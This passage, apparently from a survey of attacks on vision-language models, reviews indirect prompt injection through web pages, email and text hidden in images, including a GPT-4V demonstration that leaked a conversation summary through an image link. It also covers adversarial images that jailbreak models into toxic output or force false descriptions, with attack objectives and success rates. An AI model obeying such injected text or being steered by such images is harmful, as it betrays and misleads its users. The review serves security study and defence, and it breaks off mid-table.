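| Model | "Yes" | "I'm sorry" | "This image is in black" | Best comparison method, "This image is in black" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
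| MiniGPT-4 | 64% | 62% | 57% | 45% |
| BLIP-2 | 60% | 60% | 54% | 43% |
| InstructBLIP | 55% | 55% | 52% | 40% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 36% | 32% | 35% | 31% |

"Yes" is a natural answer to many questions about a photograph, so some of those successes might have happened without an attack. Making the model say the image is in black is better evidence, because that is wrong for most photographs. On LLaVA-1.5, the attack beat the best comparison method by only four percentage points.

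Zeng and colleagues also plotted MiniGPT-4's internal activations as it produced the first token. The activations varied from picture to picture with the ordinary template but formed one tight cluster with the suffix added. This suggests that the text was outweighing the picture, though a two-dimensional plot is only rough evidence.

A filter that rejects improbable text cut the attack's success rate on MiniGPT-4 to 12.7%, but a modified version brought it back up to 45.9%. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their suffixes transfer poorly between very different architectures and have limited success on commercial models such as GPT-4V. An instruction written in English does not depend on transfer in the same way.

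### Text in a page, a document or an email

Greshake and colleagues introduced the term indirect prompt injection in February 2023, when companies were starting to connect chatbots to search engines and email. Until then, most research had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues argued that when an application processes material retrieved from outside, it is like running a stranger's program.

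Researchers demonstrated attacks on Bing Chat, which used GPT-4, on code-completion tools, and on their own test applications. In the sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser, Bing Chat could read the page the user was viewing. Instructions on that page affected the model's answers even when the user couldn't see them.

An attacker can leave text on a website or in a social media post and wait for a search to retrieve it. Code completion tools may pick up text planted in a public software repository. The attacker can also email the text to an inbox that an assistant processes, instead of waiting for a tool to find it. If the application saves what it retrieves to long-term memory, the injection may affect later conversations too.

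Because the attacker never needs access to the user's conversation, one page can affect everyone whose assistant retrieves it. Greshake and colleagues point out that the attack takes less technical skill, money and knowledge of the model than most attacks on machine learning systems, but the attacker still has to get the assistant to retrieve the text. The demonstrations show that these attacks were possible on working products, but not how often they would succeed.

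### Text drawn in an image

Greshake and colleagues expected attackers to hide instructions in images once models accepted image input, and built an example. By October 2023 users could upload pictures to GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, and several people soon tried such attacks. Willison (2023) recorded their results in *Multi-modal prompt injection image attacks against GPT-4V*.

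Meet Patel shared a white image with black text instructing the model to give a greeting instead of a description. When the user asked for a description, GPT-4V replied with only the greeting. Riley Goodside used text almost the same colour as its background, so the picture looked like an empty square. When asked what the picture said, GPT-4V followed the hidden instructions, replying that it didn't know and mentioning a sale at a cosmetics chain.

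Johann Rehberger's demonstration had more serious consequences. After a private conversation with GPT-4V, Rehberger uploaded a cartoon containing instructions. The model's answer included a link to an image on a server he controlled, with a summary of the conversation in the link's address. When the chat software tried to load the image, it sent the summary to the server.

This leak happened because the model followed the text in the cartoon and the software loaded an image from an address the model had produced. Willison had assumed that OpenAI would block such loading, and notes that Rehberger had reported the weakness in April. Blocking the loading would have prevented this leak, but the model would have been just as likely to follow instructions in pictures.

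Each demonstrator played both attacker and user, and a few chosen examples can't provide a success rate. GPT-4V is also long out of date. Still, the injections worked on a leading commercial model without access to its weights, whereas the images Bailey and colleagues computed for LLaVA failed on BLIP-2.

### Labels that change what the model recognises

A misleading label, such as the word "pear" on an apple, changes what the model takes the picture to show, while an injected instruction changes what the model does. Asking an unrelated question usually reveals which has happened. With the label, the model may misname the fruit but should still count the chairs in the background correctly. An instruction to reply only with a greeting can keep it from answering either question.

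Misleading labels have been a problem since at least CLIP, LLaVA's vision encoder, which learned to match pictures with descriptions. Goh and colleagues showed in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) that changing the text in a picture could make CLIP misclassify it. One likely reason is that words in photographs often name the things around them, as on shop fronts and packaging, so a model trained on many captioned pictures learns to treat words as evidence of what a picture shows.

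Later work applied the same idea to models that answer questions. Cao, Xing and colleagues (*SceneTAP*, 2024) began by testing which words mislead LLaVA-1.5. They took 100 pairs of pictures and questions that the model had answered correctly and placed a word in the middle of each picture. For a question about what someone was wearing on their wrist, the word might be a person's name, an object elsewhere in the scene or a plausible wrong answer. Words relevant to both the question and the scene misled the model most often, and words relevant to neither misled it least often.

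The label's effect also depended on its position. It was strongest near the object the question was about, though this was tested on only two pictures. In larger tests on LLaVA, labels in relevant positions also worked better than labels in the centre.

Labels pasted across the middle of a picture look out of place and may cover the object, so the model could fail simply because the object is hidden. SceneTAP aims to make the label look like part of the scene. GPT-4o receives the picture, the question and the correct answer, then chooses a wrong answer of one to three words and a surface where writing could plausibly appear, such as a wall or a sign. An image generator then draws the words there. GPT-4o rated the results between 4.7 and 6.1 out of 10 for naturalness, compared with 0.8 to 3.3 for words in the centre.

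The table shows the results for two of the four models tested. For the first four tasks, the models chose between two answers, and for the last two they answered freely.

| Task | GPT-4o, no added text | GPT-4o, word in centre | GPT-4o, SceneTAP | LLaVA-1.5, no added text | LLaVA-1.5, word in centre | LLaVA-1.5, SceneTAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects | 0.2% | 6.4% | 7.8% | 1.2% | 43.8% | 39.4% |
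| Visual attributes | 3.1% | 10.8% | 14.9% | 10.8% | 19.5% | 28.2% |
| Counting | 2.4% | 6.8% | 15.3% | 16.3% | 46.1% | 65.0% |
| Common sense | 6.6% | 26.0% | 39.0% | 9.7% | 42.9% | 44.3% |
| Questions about driving | 47.1% | 50.9% | 73.4% | 65.6% | 68.3% | 80.0% |
| General questions | 35.6% | 39.8% | 52.4% | 27.4% | 32.6% | 55.4% |

Cao and colleagues call these figures attack success rates, but on some tasks they are well above zero even without an attack, so they evidently include ordinary mistakes. For GPT-4o on driving questions, the rate rises from 47.1% without an attack to 73.4% with one, so the injected text accounts for about 26 percentage points of the 73.4%.

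The figures also mean different things for the two kinds of question. When there are only two possible answers and the label names the wrong one, any wrong answer is the one the attacker chose, so disrupting the model also delivers the attacker's answer. When the model answers freely, a wrong answer may have nothing to do with the label, so the last two rows are evidence of disruption but don't show how often the attacker's chosen answer appeared.

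Cao and colleagues also printed labels for four real scenes, placed them in the scenes and took new photographs. They report that the labels still misled models, including GPT-4o. In all of these tests, the attacker knew in advance what question the model would be asked, which someone putting up a sign in the street would not know.

### Reading an instruction and following it

To follow an instruction injected into an image, a model must both recognise the words and give them more weight than the user's request. A model can, for example, transcribe a sign that says "Keep left" without treating it as an instruction about its own answer.

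The results for misleading labels support the same conclusion. GPT-4o reads text at least as well as LLaVA-1.5, yet a word in the centre of the picture raised its error rate in recognising objects by only about six percentage points, compared with nearly 43 for LLaVA-1.5. A better model can read a label and still rely on what the rest of the picture shows. However, some experiments have found that only larger models obey instructions drawn as text in images, so greater capability does not always protect against them.

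Willison attributes prompt injection to the gullibility of language models, which are useful because they follow instructions in the text they are given. A model that ignored every instruction in a document could not fill in a form according to its printed notes when a user asked it to. The model therefore has to determine which instructions the user wants it to follow.

Developers try to improve this judgement by training models to rank instructions by source. When instructions conflict, the developer's come first, then the user's, then anything in retrieved material. insidejob (2026), an anonymous security site, lists Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini among the models trained this way, to varying degrees. In the hotel example, the model would still read the competitor's sentence, but is meant to treat it as part of a review to summarise, because a reviewer has no authority to change the traveller's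 request.

Resistance to injected text has to be part of how the model responds to text, since a written warning is just more text in the same context. When Zeng and colleagues put a warning to ignore malicious content before the prompt, the GhostPrompt attack still succeeded on MiniGPT-4 in 58.2% of trials. They computed the attack's suffix using the model's weights, so a plainly worded injection might be easier to stop.

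Ranking instructions by authority is harder when they appear in pictures. A photograph that a user uploads arrives as part of the user's message, but the words in it may come from a stranger's poster. If the model gives everything in the message the user's authority, that includes the poster's words. If it gives words in pictures no authority, it will fail a user who photographs a handwritten list of tasks and asks for help with them. Ranking does not apply to a misleading label, because the label contains no instruction.

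## How do these attacks make a model produce toxic text?

Language models learn from web text, which contains plenty of abuse, so they can write it too. Developers then train them to be polite and to refuse harmful requests. This makes abusive answers less likely, but it doesn't remove the models' ability to write them.

Suppose a user asks for a cruel letter to a neighbour. A safety-trained model is much more likely to open with something civil than with an insult. But everything in the context, including the image vectors, affects those probabilities, and an attack works by making the insult the more likely opening.

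The opening of an answer matters because each token depends on the ones before it. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Benign-to-Toxic Jailbreaking*, using an ordinary picture and no attack. They started a sentence in the model's answer and let the model finish it. On both LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, almost no continuations were harmful when the first part was mild, but about 20% were when it was extremely abusive. Most continuations of even the worst beginnings passed the classifiers, so safety training still had some effect.

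### Forcing the first few words

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack aimed only at the opening. For a conversation q and a short toxic phrase t, the objective is:

x̂ = the image x with the lowest L( opening words of M(x, q), t )

Once an answer began with harmful text, the model usually continued that way without further help from the attacker. The conversations came from a public collection of ordinary exchanges with an assistant, so the user had said nothing provocative. The attack worked in every trial on LLaVA, LLaMA-Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4.

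This is good evidence that an image can make a model abuse someone who asked an innocent question. However, Carlini and colleagues had the models' weights and knew the conversation in advance, which a third party usually would not. They also set no practical limit on how much the picture could change, though small changes were enough, and LLaVA needed the smallest. They call LLaVA ten times more vulnerable than the other models, but the average changes they report differ by a factor of only about three to five.

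Text found by automated search did much worse. When it could choose 30 tokens freely, the better of two search methods made Vicuna, the language model inside MiniGPT-4, produce the toxic phrase in at most 8% of trials. To check whether Vicuna was resistant or the searches were poor, Carlini and colleagues built test cases on GPT-2, an older model, where they already knew a successful input existed. The better method found one in only 11% of cases, and in 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens. The low figure for Vicuna was therefore weak evidence of safety, and they predicted that better searches would succeed. One such search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, soon did, with a jailbreak rate of 82% on LLaVA in the *Image Hijacks* tests.

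### One picture for many requests

Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, wanted a single picture that would work with requests they had not planned for. They collected 66 derogatory sentences about one gender, one race and humanity in general, and used this objective:

x̂ = the image x with the lowest total of − log P( yᵢ | x ) over the 66 sentences yᵢ

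The objective includes no user request. Qi and colleagues compare the method to prompt tuning, in which developers adapt a model to a task by adjusting its input instead of its weights. On this view, the picture works much like a set of examples showing the model what kind of text to write.

They then paired the picture with each of 40 harmful requests and read ten answers to each request. In the versions with a budget, the picture was a photograph of a panda. The table shows how often MiniGPT-4 produced the harmful content.

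| Input | Attacks on identity groups | Disinformation | Violence or crime | Hostility to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary picture | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% |
| Budget 16/255 | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| Budget 32/255 | 70.0% | 74.4% | 87.3% | 73.3% |
| Budget 64/255 | 77.7% | 84.4% | 81.3% | 53.3% |
| No limit | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% |
| Computed text | 58.5% | 68.9% | 24.0% | 26.7% |

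The 66 sentences were insults, but the picture also made the model more likely to help with crimes, so it had evidently weakened refusal in general as well as making certain insults more likely. However, MiniGPT-4 was a weak test of refusal, because it complied with about half of the requests about violence even with an ordinary picture.

Qi and colleagues also used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of unfinished sentences, and took the 1,225 most likely to provoke a toxic ending. An automatic classifier rated 34.8% of MiniGPT-4's answers toxic with the ordinary picture and 67.2% with a picture altered within a budget of 64/255. The version of LLaVA in this study used LLaMA-2-Chat, a language model with more thorough safety training. A picture computed for this version raised its rate from 9.2% to 52.3%.

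Pictures also had some effect on models they were not computed for. The best picture computed for MiniGPT-4 raised InstructBLIP's rate from 34.2% to 57.5%, but raised LLaVA's only from 9.2% to 17.9%. MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP contain the same language model, which may explain the difference. For each pair of models, Qi and colleagues reported the strongest of four pictures, so a typical picture would do worse.

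These transfer results are still much better than the zeros Bailey and colleagues recorded on BLIP-2. The looser criterion probably explains part of the difference, because any abusive answer counts as toxic, so an attack can succeed by steering the model only roughly.

### Attacking through the vision encoder alone

The attacks above require gradients from the whole model. Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2024), in *Jailbreak in Pieces*, needed only the vision encoder, which for many models is the published CLIP. Their objective doesn't mention the model's answer:

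x̂ = the image x with the smallest distance between ψ(x) and ψ(x_h)

Here ψ is the vision encoder and x_h is a picture of something the model should refuse to discuss. The attack image looks harmless to a person, but ψ maps it to vectors close to those of x_h. The typed request is also inoffensive, because the forbidden subject is conveyed only through the image. Shayegani and colleagues argue that this gets around safety training that covered only text.

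Shayegani and colleagues tested eight kinds of content that OpenAI prohibits. Three volunteers, who saw the answers but not the inputs, judged whether each answer was harmful. The most effective type of image succeeded in 87.0% of trials on LLaVA and 63.3% on LLaMA-Adapter V2. For hateful content, the rates were 98% and 69%, and for harassment, 88% and 54%. The researchers warn against concluding that LLaMA-Adapter V2 is safer, because it is worse at understanding pictures.

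The attack succeeded less than 1% of the time on both models when its target was CLIP's vector for a written phrase instead of a picture. CLIP puts pictures and text in separate regions of its vector space, so an image pushed towards the text region may end up unlike anything the rest of the model has learned to interpret. Bailey and colleagues had similar trouble making an image's vectors resemble a written claim.

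### Continuing abuse and starting it

Kim and colleagues found a weakness in the kind of objective Qi and colleagues used. After the first word or two of a derogatory sentence, the model tends to continue the abuse anyway, so most of the computation goes into helping it continue rather than making it start.

Their alternative puts harmless words before the toxic one:

- continuing: make − log P( next toxic word | toxic words so far, x ) small
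- starting: make − log P( toxic word | harmless words so far, x ) small

The new images used a mixture of the two objectives. Kim and colleagues compared them with images computed only for continuing, all with a budget of 32/255. One test used RealToxicityPrompts, where 71.4% of the prompts contain openly toxic language. Another used AdvBench, a set of harmful requests of which only 1.5% do. These are the shares of answers that Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier, scored as toxic:

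| Model and prompts | Ordinary picture | Continuing only | With starting added |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP, RealToxicityPrompts | 29.4% | 51.6% | 75.0% |
| InstructBLIP, AdvBench | 1.2% | 4.8% | 43.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5, RealToxicityPrompts | 45.1% | 63.8% | 64.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5, AdvBench | 0.1% | 1.3% | 14.9% |

The older type of adversarial image raised the rate of toxic output by about 20 percentage points when the prompt was already offensive, but hardly at all when it was politely worded. The new objective made a large difference on AdvBench, but it made almost none for LLaVA-1.5 on RealToxicityPrompts, where the model only had to continue the prompt.

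AdvBench prompts are harmlessly worded but ask for things a model should refuse, so this experiment doesn't show that the same image would make a model insult someone who asked a harmless question. Carlini and colleagues' test comes closer to that case, but it used a phrase and a conversation fixed in advance.

Too much emphasis on starting made InstructBLIP's answers less coherent and turned them into long runs of obscenity. The new images also transferred unevenly between models. Those made for InstructBLIP did up to 13 points better than the older type on MiniGPT-4, but no transferred image gained more than four points on LLaVA.

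### The Florida study

Mia and Amini (2025), in *JaiLIP*, changed how the computation limits the damage to the picture. Instead of a fixed budget for each pixel, their objective adds a penalty for the average squared change:

x̂ = the image x with the lowest value of (average squared change from the original) + c · (loss on the toxic sentences)

The number c sets the balance between preserving the picture and making the attack work. A few pixels can change a lot if most change little. Much like Qi and colleagues' work, the attack used 66 derogatory sentences and no typed request. On RealToxicityPrompts, it raised the share of toxic answers from 33.7% to 69.2% on BLIP-2 and from 28.0% to 66.4% on MiniGPT-4. The best fixed-budget images in the same experiment reached 64.0% on BLIP-2 and 57.1% on MiniGPT-4.

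Mia and Amini call the changes imperceptible, but their evidence is similarity scores, not tests with people. On one standard measure, where identical pictures score 1, their image scored 0.47. An image made with a fixed budget of 16/255 scored 0.60, so it was closer to the original by that measure.

A second test used 150 questions about transport, with GPT-5 judging the answers. The attack raised the share of unsafe answers from 30.0% to 75.3% on BLIP-2 and from 46.7% to 84.7% on MiniGPT-4. In the published example, the question was how to roll through stop signs without being caught. With the ordinary picture, BLIP-2 repeated the question, so the attack had no refusal to overcome. With the altered picture, it gave a list of steps, including coming to a complete stop.

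Zimmerman's *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards*, the university's June 2026 article about the work, warns that small businesses often use the kind of small model that is vulnerable. It says that harmful responses nearly doubled overall. That fits MiniGPT-4's result on the transport questions, but the other three comparisons show increases of between two and two and a half times. Both models tested are research models from 2023, so the results are a poor guide to the models a business would use in 2026.

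All five of these visual studies altered the whole image rather than adding an adversarial patch, and some set no limit on the change. The closest patch result is Lan and colleagues' attack on LLaVA-1.5, but it produced criticism, which need not be abusive. Since patches matched full-image perturbations at forcing a fixed sentence, they could probably produce toxic text too, but this would need to be tested separately.

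### Toxic output from typed prompts

An attacker can also use manipulative prompts to get a model to produce abusive text. In the 2026 journal article *Unmasking Toxicity and Vulnerabilities in Large Vision-Language Models*, Erol, Padhi and colleagues tested prompts modelled on the ways people manipulate each other. The prompts needed little computing power and no gradients, so the method also works on closed models.

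Across the models tested, the mean was 19.32% for toxicity and 12.36% for insults. The three most vulnerable models were:

| Model | Toxic answers | Insulting answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 46.93% | 47.94% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-13B | 23.81% | 14.62% |
| Grok-2-Vision-1212 | 17.98% | 12.27% |

Two of these three are commercial models, so a large company's safety training did not guarantee a low rate. None of the three is still current. Dark humour was one of the most effective strategies, perhaps because a joke gives the model a context in which cruelty is normal. Another was to ask the model to complete a toxic prompt that combined text and a picture, so that the model only had to continue existing abuse, as in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

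An earlier version of the study, *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Erol, Padhi and colleagues, 2025), reported lower means of 16.13% and 9.75%. It covered only five open models. The journal version added closed ones, including Gemini, GPT and Grok models, so its higher means don't show that models became more toxic between the two versions.

These tests are evidence about jailbreaks by users, because the person who typed the manipulative prompt also received the answer. A third party who hides text in a web page would also have to overcome the user's own request.

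### How researchers score toxicity

Most of these studies rely on classifiers, programs that score text. Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit, and Detoxify, an open alternative, separately score qualities such as threats, profanity and attacks on identity from 0 to 1. Qi and colleagues counted an answer as toxic if any of six scores was above 0.5, so an answer scoring 0.51 counts the same as one scoring 0.99. *ToViLaG* (2023) points out that the share of answers above such a threshold can understate toxicity, because it ignores how many samples are toxic and how toxic they are.

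Classifiers also depend heavily on particular words. Erol and colleagues noted this bias in Perspective API in the 2025 version of their study, which included a manual check of 200 answers. A polite sentence saying that some group doesn't deserve to vote might get a low toxicity score, while a sentence that quotes a slur to condemn it might get a high one.

Carlini and colleagues used an even simpler test, which counted an answer as toxic if the target word appeared anywhere in it. In a few of their text experiments, the model produced the abusive phrase and then took it back by calling it a joke or noting that such language was inappropriate, but these answers still counted as successes.

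A classifier that receives only the answer can't detect abuse that depends on the picture. For example, "This would suit your family" is friendly if the picture shows a house but insulting if it shows a rubbish tip. *ShieldVLM* (2025) calls this implicit toxicity, meaning harm that comes from the combination of image and text. *ELITE*, a safety benchmark for vision-language models, responds to the broader problem that automated evaluation often misses subtle risks or misjudges answers.

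Kim and colleagues scored the same answers with four different judges. Two were the classifiers above, and the others were Llama Guard 3, a model trained to label text as safe or unsafe, and GPT-4o. These are InstructBLIP's results on AdvBench:

| Judge | Ordinary picture | Continuing only | With starting added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 1.2% | 4.8% | 43.5% |
| Detoxify | 0.6% | 7.8% | 44.3% |
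| GPT-4o | 14.3% | 48.3% | 76.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 62.1% | 77.9% | 83.6% |

With an ordinary picture, the rate is about 1% or 62% depending on the judge. A likely reason is that Llama Guard 3 flags polite instructions for doing something harmful, while the first two judges look for abusive language. The choice of judge also affects how well the older images seem to work. They had almost no effect on these requests when scored by Perspective API, but more than tripled the rate when scored by GPT-4o. The first two judges are more relevant to toxicity in the sense of abusive language.

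### Why rates from different studies cannot be ranked

The choice of prompts affects measured toxicity as much as the choice of judge. *VHELM* (2024) measured the fraction of toxic content in 22 models' answers to MM-SafetyBench, a set of safety questions, and the highest result was 0.3%. Many of these models were weaker than Gemini-2.0-Flash, which gave toxic answers to 46.93% of the manipulative prompts in Erol and colleagues' study. The two studies used different questions, so readers can't use these figures to judge which model is safer.

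Models with similar names can also differ widely in how often they produce toxic text. On RealToxicityPrompts with an ordinary picture, "LLaVA" had a rate of 9.2% in Qi and colleagues' study, while LLaVA-1.5 had a rate of 45.1% in Kim and colleagues'. The first contained LLaMA-2-Chat and the second Vicuna, so the gap probably has more to do with the language models' safety training than with the pictures.

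Results can differ between papers even when the model, classifier and source of prompts are the same. On MiniGPT-4, Mia and Amini's attack reached 66.4%, about nine points above the 57.1% they measured for the best fixed-budget image. Two years earlier, Qi and colleagues had reported 67.2% for a fixed-budget image on the same model. Comparing the 66.4% with the 67.2% would make the newer attack look slightly worse, although it did better in the one experiment that ran both methods.

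## How do these attacks make a model say false things or describe what is not there?

An attacker may choose the false statement that a model makes, or may only cause the model to make an unpredictable error. Suppose a hiker uploads a photograph of a poisonous mushroom and asks what it is. If an attacker has altered the photograph so that the model calls the mushroom edible, the output is misleading in the way the attacker intended. If the alteration only confuses the model, the model might hallucinate an object that the attacker did not choose, such as a teapot.

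The hiker would probably notice the teapot and ignore the answer, but a program that uses the model's descriptions without a person checking them might act on that answer.

### How changed image vectors lead to false answers

The language model has no access to the picture except through the image vectors. If an attack changes those vectors, the model may give an answer that fits them well and is still wrong about the picture. Two simple objectives show the difference between a chosen falsehood and an uncontrolled one:

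- chosen: make the distance between ψ(x′) and ψ(x_t) as small as possible
- uncontrolled: make the distance between ψ(x′) and ψ(x) as large as possible

Here ψ is again the vision encoder, x′ is the altered copy of picture x, and x_t is a picture of whatever the attacker wants the model to report. The first objective, which Shayegani and colleagues also used for jailbreaks, moves the vectors of x′ towards those of x_t. The second only moves them away from those of x. Because the language model is trained to turn image vectors into fluent descriptions, it often fluently describes something other than what x shows.

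In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), matching a picture's vectors to a chosen target made a model describe a military tank as an ambulance. But the model's answers to further questions may not fit such a falsehood. One picture in *Replace-then-Perturb* (2024) showed an apple among books, pencils and alphabet blocks. An attack on the image vectors made the model report a baseball, but its answers to follow-up questions were unnatural, probably because the target was just "a baseball", with no information about the books and pencils around it. The Eiffel Tower image produced more consistent answers when it worked, perhaps because Bailey and colleagues had computed it from answers to many questions.

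The attack in *Break the Visual Perception* (2024) disrupts the encoder's output vectors, causing errors that the attacker does not control. The model described a picture of monkeys on a tree as "a person holding a cup" and a row of police cars as a white building with a clock. For some pictures, it only repeated a few words over and over.

An attacker can also give the model a false claim of their choice without computing anything, for example by writing the wrong breed name on a photo of an animal.

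### Early results on OpenFlamingo

Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, tried both kinds of attack on OpenFlamingo, an open version of the Flamingo model, with white-box access. They studied third parties who harm honest users, so they used perturbation budgets of 1/255 and 4/255, small enough that people can hardly see the changes to the image.

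Their untargeted attack made the correct caption as improbable as possible. The CIDEr score, which measures how closely a caption's wording matches captions written by people, fell from 84.0 on clean pictures to 9.6 at 1/255 and 1.7 at 4/255. Human captions assigned to the wrong pictures at random scored about 3, so the model's captions at 4/255 matched less well than random ones.

At 1/255, the model described a herd of grazing horses as a giraffe trying to drink from a bucket, and a Japanese meal as Serena Williams and her husband at an inauguration. At 4/255, some captions were much stranger, including an armadillo riding an armadillo and the words "spider web" repeated many times. Schlarmann and Hein did not select these examples for effect. The examples suggest that a stronger attack can produce less believable captions, though eight pictures are too few to be sure.

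The targeted attack succeeded if the answer contained the whole of a chosen sentence:

| Chosen sentence | 1/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| "Please reset your password" | 51.7% | 100% |
| "A person suffers severe side effects after vaccination" | 4.0% | 83.8% |

The longer sentence was much harder to deliver at the smaller budget.

Spoiling a caption took far less computation than making the model output a chosen sentence when Schlarmann and Hein compared the two attacks on 100 pictures at 1/255. They gave both attacks the same amount of computation at each step of the comparison. With a small amount, the untargeted attack lowered the caption score to 38.6, while the targeted attack never produced its sentence. With ten times as much, the caption score was 19.4 and the targeted attack's success rate was 12%. That rate reached 83% only with 500 times the original amount.

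Newer models are also vulnerable to untargeted attacks. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) found that such attacks made LLaVA-1.5 and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision less accurate at answering questions about pictures. Llama 3.2 Vision was less accurate without an attack but lost less accuracy under one, so a model that does better on ordinary tests is not necessarily harder to disrupt. Because the attacks were untargeted, these results don't show whether an attacker could make either model give a specific false answer.

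### Making a model deny that an object is there

The Vision-language model Manipulation Attack, or VMA, aims to control every token of the output. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, tested it with white-box access to LLaVA, Qwen2-VL, Phi3 and DeepSeek-VL. The objective was the usual one for a targeted attack, but they improved the way the computation searches for the image. Across five prompts, ten pictures and ten chosen sentences, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time. (The published rates for Phi3 and DeepSeek-VL are identical on four of the five prompts, so one of the rows may contain a copying error.)

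In a hallucination test, Wang, Wang and colleagues also asked four models whether a plainly visible object was in each of 518 pictures, and tried to make them say no. Without an attack, the models wrongly denied the object between 0.3% and 6.7% of the time. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, they did so at least 98.97% of the time.

This is really a test of a chosen falsehood, since the attacker decided in advance that the answer would be no. The model also denies an object that is in the picture, whereas hallucination usually means describing something extra. But the denial sometimes led to a real hallucination. In examples from the preprint of *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, LLaVA denied that a picture contained a train, then described a truck driving down a dirt road. Phi3 denied the same train and described a car with a DJ booth on its roof.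 The attack seems to have forced only the denial. The model then described something else in the train's place, much as a model that has started an answer with abuse tends to continue it.

Some altered images also made LLaVA give false answers to general-knowledge questions. One made it name One World Trade Center as the skyscraper that opened on Fifth Avenue in 1931, and another made it credit Vint Cerf with inventing the World Wide Web. LLaVA repeated each false answer when the question was reworded, but the published examples cover only three topics.

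VMA transfers poorly to models with a different architecture, which Wang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge limits its use in real attacks. It is also harder to make a model output longer target sentences.

### Attacks that make hallucination more common

In *Mirage in the Eyes*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe an attack that increases hallucination without controlling what the model hallucinates. They began with a pattern in the example answers that developers use to train many open models. These answers first describe the picture, then move on to general remarks, minor details or associations. Models trained on them also write in two parts, and the second part has less to do with the picture.

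Tokens called attention sinks often appear where the first part ends. To compute each new token, a language model gives every earlier token a weight, called attention. Attention sinks are the few tokens that get a very high weight from all the tokens that follow. Most of them mean little by themselves. In LLaVA-1.5's answers, up to 73.5% were punctuation marks, articles and similar words. Wang, Zhang and colleagues argue that these tokens hold a rough and partly wrong summary of the image and the question. The model then relies on this summary more than on the image vectors, and describes things that are not there.

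The attack computes an image that encourages such tokens:

x̂ = the image x with the lowest value of (attention loss) + α · (summary loss)

The attention loss is small when later tokens give a high weight to one likely sink token. The summary loss is small when that token's vector resembles the average vector of the picture and question. The number α sets the balance between the two. Neither loss includes a target sentence, so the attacker can't predict what the model will invent.

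GPT-4 checked the descriptions sentence by sentence against human notes on each picture. With budgets between 2/255 and 8/255, the share of hallucinated sentences rose by up to 10.90% and the share of hallucinated words by up to 12.74%. The highest share of hallucinated words was 75.74%, but the largest rise was small enough that most of those words would have been wrong without the attack. The effect is modest compared with VMA's forced denials, which almost always succeeded.

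The attack is designed to keep the answers fluent, and they stayed about the same length, so a reader would have little reason to suspect them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also report that the attack transferred to models they had no access to, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. An attack that only makes a model's existing mistakes more frequent may transfer more easily than one that must make the model produce a particular sentence.

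Hallucination can also be a side effect of hiding an object from a model. Guesmi and Shafique (2026), in *Do Not Leave a Gap*, studied attacks that stop a model from mentioning an object in a picture, which people might use to protect their privacy. An earlier method, VIP, weakens the influence of the image vectors for the object's region. In one example, it hid a person in a scene with pigeons and a park bench, but the model then mentioned a fire hydrant and called the scene an abstract painting. Ordinary blurring and masking can have a similar effect. In a picture of a farmyard fence, covering the chickens led the model to report dogs or cows.

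Guesmi and Shafique think the model hallucinates objects to fill a gap in the picture's representation. Their method instead makes the vectors for the object's region resemble those of the background. On InstructBLIP, VIP and the new method each hid the object in more than 90% of pictures from ImageNet, a standard image collection. The hallucination rate was 0.43 with VIP and 0.19 with the new method.

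These rates may be unreliable. The study defines hallucination as the share of mentioned objects that are new and that a separate detector can't find in the picture. It defines preservation as the share of originally mentioned objects that the model still mentions. These definitions don't require the two shares to add up to 1, yet they add up to exactly 1 in 23 of the 24 results for attacked pictures. The published hallucination rates may reflect objects that went missing from the description as much as objects the model made up. In a smaller test where the figures don't follow this pattern so closely, the new method still did best, with a hallucination rate of 0.08 compared with up to 0.28 for the alternatives.

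If the explanation is right, a model misleadingly omits an object that has been carefully hidden, but hallucinates when the hiding is careless. A careful attack can also substitute one thing for another. In a photograph of a coral reef, the new method replaced the hidden object with a sea urchin. This is false but fits the scene, so a reader would be unlikely to question it.

### Disruption and delivery on the same answers

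*VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) measured both disruption and delivery on 6,615 pairs of answers, each pairing a model's answer for a clean picture with its answer for an altered copy. Liu and Lao tried to deliver seven phrases, including an invitation to visit a website, a false claim about an election and a request for the user's card number. The seven pictures they used were three photographs, a scanned bill, and screenshots of a web page, computer code and a chat.

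Liu and Lao first computed an image to make a group of models output the chosen phrase whatever the question. This image looked nothing like an ordinary photograph. They then used AnyAttack, a separate network that other researchers had already trained, to convert the image into a faint pattern. Liu and Lao limited the pattern to a budget of 16/255 and added it to each of the seven pictures.

The first stage used groups of two, three and four models. Every model in a group was then asked 15 harmless questions about each altered picture, giving 7 phrases × 7 pictures × (2 + 3 + 4) models × 15 questions = 6,615 pairs. All four models were small, with fewer than four billion parameters.

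Liu and Lao measured disruption in two ways. A program compared the wording of the two answers and counted a change if their similarity was below 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judged whether the content had changed substantially. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also looked for traces of the attacker's phrase that were absent from the clean answer. It counted related vocabulary and even loosely related themes, so the "any trace" column below uses a very generous definition of delivery.

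| Model | Pairs | Wording changed | Content changed substantially | Any trace of the chosen content | Chosen phrase, exact or nearly so |
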